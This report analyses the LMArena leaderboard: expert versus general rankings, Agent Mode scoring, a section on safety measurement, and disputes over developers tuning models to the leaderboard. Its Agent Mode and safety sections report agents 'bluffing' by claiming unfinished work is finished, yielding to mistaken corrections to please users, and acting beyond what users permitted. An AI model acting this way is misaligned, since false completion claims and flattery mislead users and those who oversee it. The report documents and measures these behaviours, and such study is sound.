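Grok leads the other model by five points on general prompts and trails it by 105 on expert prompts. On those scores, replacing about one general prompt in twenty with an expert prompt would tie the two. The top of the general ranking can therefore depend on how many experts happen to visit.

Models that reason at length before answering generally did better with experts. Their median difference was +15, compared with −9 for other models. One exception was Opus 4.5, which gained more without extended reasoning (+85) than with it (+52).

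LMArena says the expert ranking separates models better because experts have higher standards. But the questions are also harder, so the analysis can't separate the effect of better judges from that of harder questions. Experts are presumably more likely to catch an error in their own field, but their votes are still preferences, and a wide gap between two models doesn't prove that the experts chose correctly. Even so, the expert leaderboard is a better guide than the overall one for a specialist picking a chatbot.

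### Agent mode

Some tasks are too long to judge by comparing two answers side by side. In 2024 a host of the Latent Space podcast asked how the Arena could handle tasks such as coding, where voters' skill varies widely. Angelopoulos replied that preference shouldn't be the only signal for such tasks, and that letting people run the code would help.

Agent Mode, launched in June 2026, takes that idea much further. A user gives a whole job, such as building a website, to one randomly chosen model, which can search the web, write files and run commands. There is only one answer, so Arena compares how sessions turn out with each model and with the average model, instead of using Bradley-Terry. Random assignment keeps stronger models from systematically getting easier jobs or more patient users.

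In one week before the launch, users gave agents 160,480 tasks. Writing code made up 17.5% and debugging it 8.9%, together about 26%, in line with the 20–30% Chiang gave for developers with coding questions two years earlier. Research made up 10.8%, and planning and brainstorming 10.6%. People may bring different questions to a battle than they give to agents.

Since November the main score has been an equal average of four signals, which Arena (2026) defines as follows:

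- **Task completion.** How often users confirm that the job is done.
- **Praise vs complaint.** Whether users' messages contain more explicit praise than complaint.
- **Steerability.** Whether the model's next reply satisfies a user who has corrected it.
- **Bash reliability.** How quickly the model recovers after its own mistake makes a typed computer command fail.

Only the last of these is independent of the user's opinion. Even task completion depends on the user clicking to approve the work, and users can be wrong. Arena found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as finished, which it calls "bluffing", and a user who believes the agent may well approve the job.

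Steerability has a similar weakness. An agent that accepts a user's mistaken correction will probably satisfy the user, while one that rejects it may not. Arena reports from its own data that agents which push back usually sound firm but rarely keep to their position, so the worry is more than theoretical. Agent Mode covers more realistic work than battles do, but it could reward both confident errors and flattery.

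### The safety gap

A vote for the more helpful answer doesn't measure whether that answer was safe to give. Chiang and colleagues admitted they had overlooked safety and suggested a parallel way of testing it. The team later started Red Team Arena, a game in which players try to get a model to break its rules. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that the game suits a ranking because each attempt clearly succeeds or fails, so the same kind of statistics can rate both players and models.

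The company added a second measure in 2026, the Arena Alignment Index, which uses records of Agent Mode sessions. According to Arena, it counts how often agents act beyond what the user asked or permitted, attribute things to the user that the evidence contradicts, or claim to have finished when they haven't. Counting false claims of completion measures bluffing without relying on the user to notice it.

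The index is separate from the main agent score, so a model can rank highly for its work while doing badly on alignment. The index covers only how an agent behaves while doing a job, and none of its three measures tests whether a model will help with a dangerous request. In an ordinary battle, someone who makes such a request may well vote for the model that complies.

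## Checking whether developers can tune models to the leaderboard

Voters' blind spots would affect the ranking even if developers ignored it, but developers care a lot about where their models place. Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were evaluating billions of dollars of investment by the Arena's scores. According to TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* (2026), Chiang and Angelopoulos say nobody can game the Arena the way they might game a static benchmark.

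Fresh questions make the test harder to memorise, but a developer can still try several versions of a model and publish the one with the luckiest score, or train a model to suit the people who vote. New votes gradually correct for the luck but not for the training. Outsiders can also cast dishonest votes, a risk that *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes for voting sites that lack bot protection and other defences.

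### Memorising the questions

Arena said in June 2026 that about 80% of the queries it receives each day are new. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar estimate in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using 197,217 prompts that Arena had sent to models made by Cohere, the chatbot developer where several of the researchers work. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025.

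A developer who trains on old prompts benefits most from those that repeat from one month to the next. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January, or 9% counting very similar ones. Suppose a model wins 50% of the time, and memorised answers raise its win rate to 70% on 9% of prompts. Its overall win rate would rise to 51.8%, adding about 12 points to its score. That could change the order near the top, although Arena's cap on the most repeated prompts should reduce the effect.

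It is unclear from the 80% figure how different a query must be to count as new. This matters because Yang and colleagues found that training on reworded questions can also inflate a score. Even entirely new questions can come from the same sort of people as earlier ones, with similar preferences in answers.

### Picking the luckiest variant

Developers routinely test unreleased models in battles under code names before deciding which to publish. Two years after the launch, LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 such tests and more than 400 public models.

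Suppose a developer tests five equally good variants, and each score has a 95% margin of error of 10 points after 3,000 votes. The standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is then 10/1.96, or about 5.1 points. The highest of five such errors averages 1.16 times that, so the top variant's score is about 6 points too high on average.

The lucky variant's advantage should not carry over to new votes. If 9,000 arrive after its release, the 3,000 test votes make up a quarter of the total, and the advantage shrinks to about 1.5 points. Angelopoulos made this argument to Latent Space in 2024, saying that in the long run there is "way more fresh data" than the data used to compare the variants. He was right that the effect of luck fades, but the score is still too high just after the release, when it probably gets the most attention.

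Singh and colleagues tried to measure how much testing went on. They combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers, but those records left out private tests. So between January and March 2025 they collected another 5,864 battles from the site, in which they asked the hidden models who had trained them. They found 27 models from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. These counts are estimates, because a model can be wrong about who made it, and the researchers couldn't trace another 14 models to any developer.

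The main dispute was over the size of the advantage. The first version of the paper used a simulation to estimate it at about 100 points. LMArena rejected that number in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily and that its own analysis gave about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

In the revised version of May 2025, Singh and colleagues estimate that the best scorer among 50 identical variants, with 3,000 votes each, would land about 18 points above their true score, although one summary box still has the 100-point figure. They multiply the standard error of 6.34 points by √(2 ln 50), which overestimates the average for a group this small. The exact average is about 14 points, so the two sides' estimates are fairly close.

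They still disagree about variants that differ in quality. The revised paper estimates that testing 20 such variants gains about 50 points. In another of its examples, the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. Using the exact average again, the top scorer would beat the average variant by about 47 points. About 43 of those points would reflect voters' real preference for that variant, and 4 would be luck.

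In the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, the company objects that the paper conflates these two effects, and says that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". That is a good answer to the concern about luck, but it doesn't address unequal access, because a developer who compares 27 variants on the Arena will usually beat an equally capable one who submits a single model.

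Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real site, submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. Arena was right, but a developer who can choose between the two copies can keep the higher score. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

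### Unequal access to tests and battle data

Singh and colleagues accused the Arena of having an "unstated policy" that let a few favoured developers test many variants. They found no private models from academic labs. The Arena replied that its policy had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

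Under LMSYS's 2024 policy, only publicly available models would appear on the leaderboard. But Arena promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear.

Battles also give developers data, because a developer that runs its own model can keep every prompt it receives. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the battles the researchers sampled, while the highest rate for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. These peaks are rough because they come from only 100 to 152 battles a day. Testing more variants also brings in more data. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

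Arena also objected to the paper's figure of 8.8% for open-source models' share of the data, because it left out open-weight models such as Llama. Arena put the share for all open models at 40.9%. That is close to the paper's own total of 38.5%, which combines 29.7% for open-weight models with the 8.8%. Arena also said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. That may be sensible, but it means the developers already in the lead collect the most data.

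Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although the official list of retired models had only 47. This affected about 88% of open-weight models, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

A retired model keeps a score based on the questions people asked while it was active. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model with excellent Russian that left early got little credit for it. The researchers simulated this with four invented models and two kinds of task, and found that retiring one model before the mix of tasks changed altered the final ranking. This shows that the problem can occur, but the simulation doesn't measure how much it affects the Arena because the invented models differed sharply between tasks.

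Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, says that reweighting keeps scores unbiased no matter how often each model appears. Reweighting can correct for uneven numbers of battles, but it can't make up for missing votes on questions a retired model never answered.

### Training a model to please the voters

Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data helps by training three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of Arena data in the training data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts that Chiang's group built. GPT-4o judged the responses.

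| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% relative gain. Arena objected that the experiment provides no evidence about a gain on the Arena itself, because Arena-Hard is a static benchmark with an LLM judge and no human votes. The objection is fair about the size of the gain, and the 112% should not be converted into Arena points. But Arena-Hard results closely follow the Arena's, so a large gain on Arena-Hard is at least a warning that developers may be able to tune models to the Arena too.

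Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the models had only been fitted to the Arena. But MMLU also failed to measure what made Vicuna more useful than LLaMA, and Arena data might have improved Cohere's model in ways MMLU doesn't measure either. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have needed to test the three copies with people who don't use the Arena.

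*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the same concern about models overfitting to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard. Voters' taste is also predictable enough for a program to imitate. In July 2026 Arena launched AutoEvals. According to the company's *Product Changelog*, AutoEvals ranks models using reward models, which are programs that learn from millions of users' preferences how to score answers. A developer with enough battle data could presumably build something similar and train a model to score well on it.

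The best-known case is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025 a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the model Meta had released, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The public version lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled answers and did much worse on the Arena.

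The company published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the public version to the site. It said in a statement quoted by Willison that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its rules.

New votes would not have solved this. Suppose Arena voters like an expressive style enough to raise a model's score by 40 points. The advantage will be about the same after 100,000 votes as after 3,000. Style control can remove part of this advantage, as it did for the experimental Maverick, but it adjusts only for features someone has thought to measure.

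The company doesn't object to all such tuning. The Decoder quotes its view that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". Its complaint about Maverick was that Meta had not been clear about what it had submitted. If Meta had released the same crowd-pleasing model to everyone, the high rank would have been legitimate by the Arena's rules. The model's usefulness would still have depended on whether the answers that win votes also serve people well, which can't be determined from the votes.

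### What the company changed

Arena promised three changes in its reply to the study and has made all of them in some form. It now states in its policy that developers may test multiple variants, and it keeps a public list of retired models.

It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score would be marked provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes after release. The "preliminary" tag that Arena introduced in September 2025 covers any model tested anonymously before release, but it stays until "enough" fresh votes arrive, which is vaguer than 2,000. Even the original threshold was low. With 3,000 test votes and 2,000 fresh ones, the lucky variant in the earlier example would keep about 3.6 of its 6 extra points. Ranking released models on fresh votes alone would remove the whole advantage.

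Arena also tightened its rules on mismatched models. The April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows a ranking shortly before general release only if the developer confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

Singh and colleagues had asked for more than this:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
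|---|---|
| Publish every test score, with no retraction | Developers see test results privately and can withdraw a model |
| Cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time | No stated cap, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No quota |
| Choose pairs by how much a vote would reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
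| List every retired model | Public list |

Pre-release testing is still a good source of data for developers, because Arena shares conversations from the tests to help them improve their models. Arena guarantees that at least 20% of battles involve only public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one.

### Who pays for the Arena

In 2024 Angelopoulos told Latent Space that trust was the team's main priority and that "we're not like trying to make a buck". But in September 2025 the Arena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other companies detailed analysis of how models perform with the Arena's users. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026, more than three times the rate in December. The income depends on how much customers use the service and isn't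 guaranteed to recur, which gives Arena a reason to keep them happy.

When the project became a company, LMArena pledged to stay "neutral, open, and accessible to everyone". TechCrunch described the companies LMArena ranks as also its backers, and the March 2026 interview with Chiang and Angelopoulos addressed this conflict of interest. The founders call their safeguard "structural neutrality" and say payment cannot change a model's public rank.

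Singh and colleagues accused the Arena of favouring large developers, but not of selling ranks. Outsiders can check part of the founders' claim with the published code and votes, but they can't recompute the whole leaderboard because most of the data is private.

Payment could also help a developer even if no one alters the ranking. A company that buys a detailed analysis of what Arena users like can use it to train its next model. That model would earn its higher rank from real votes, but developers who can't afford the service would have less information about users' preferences.
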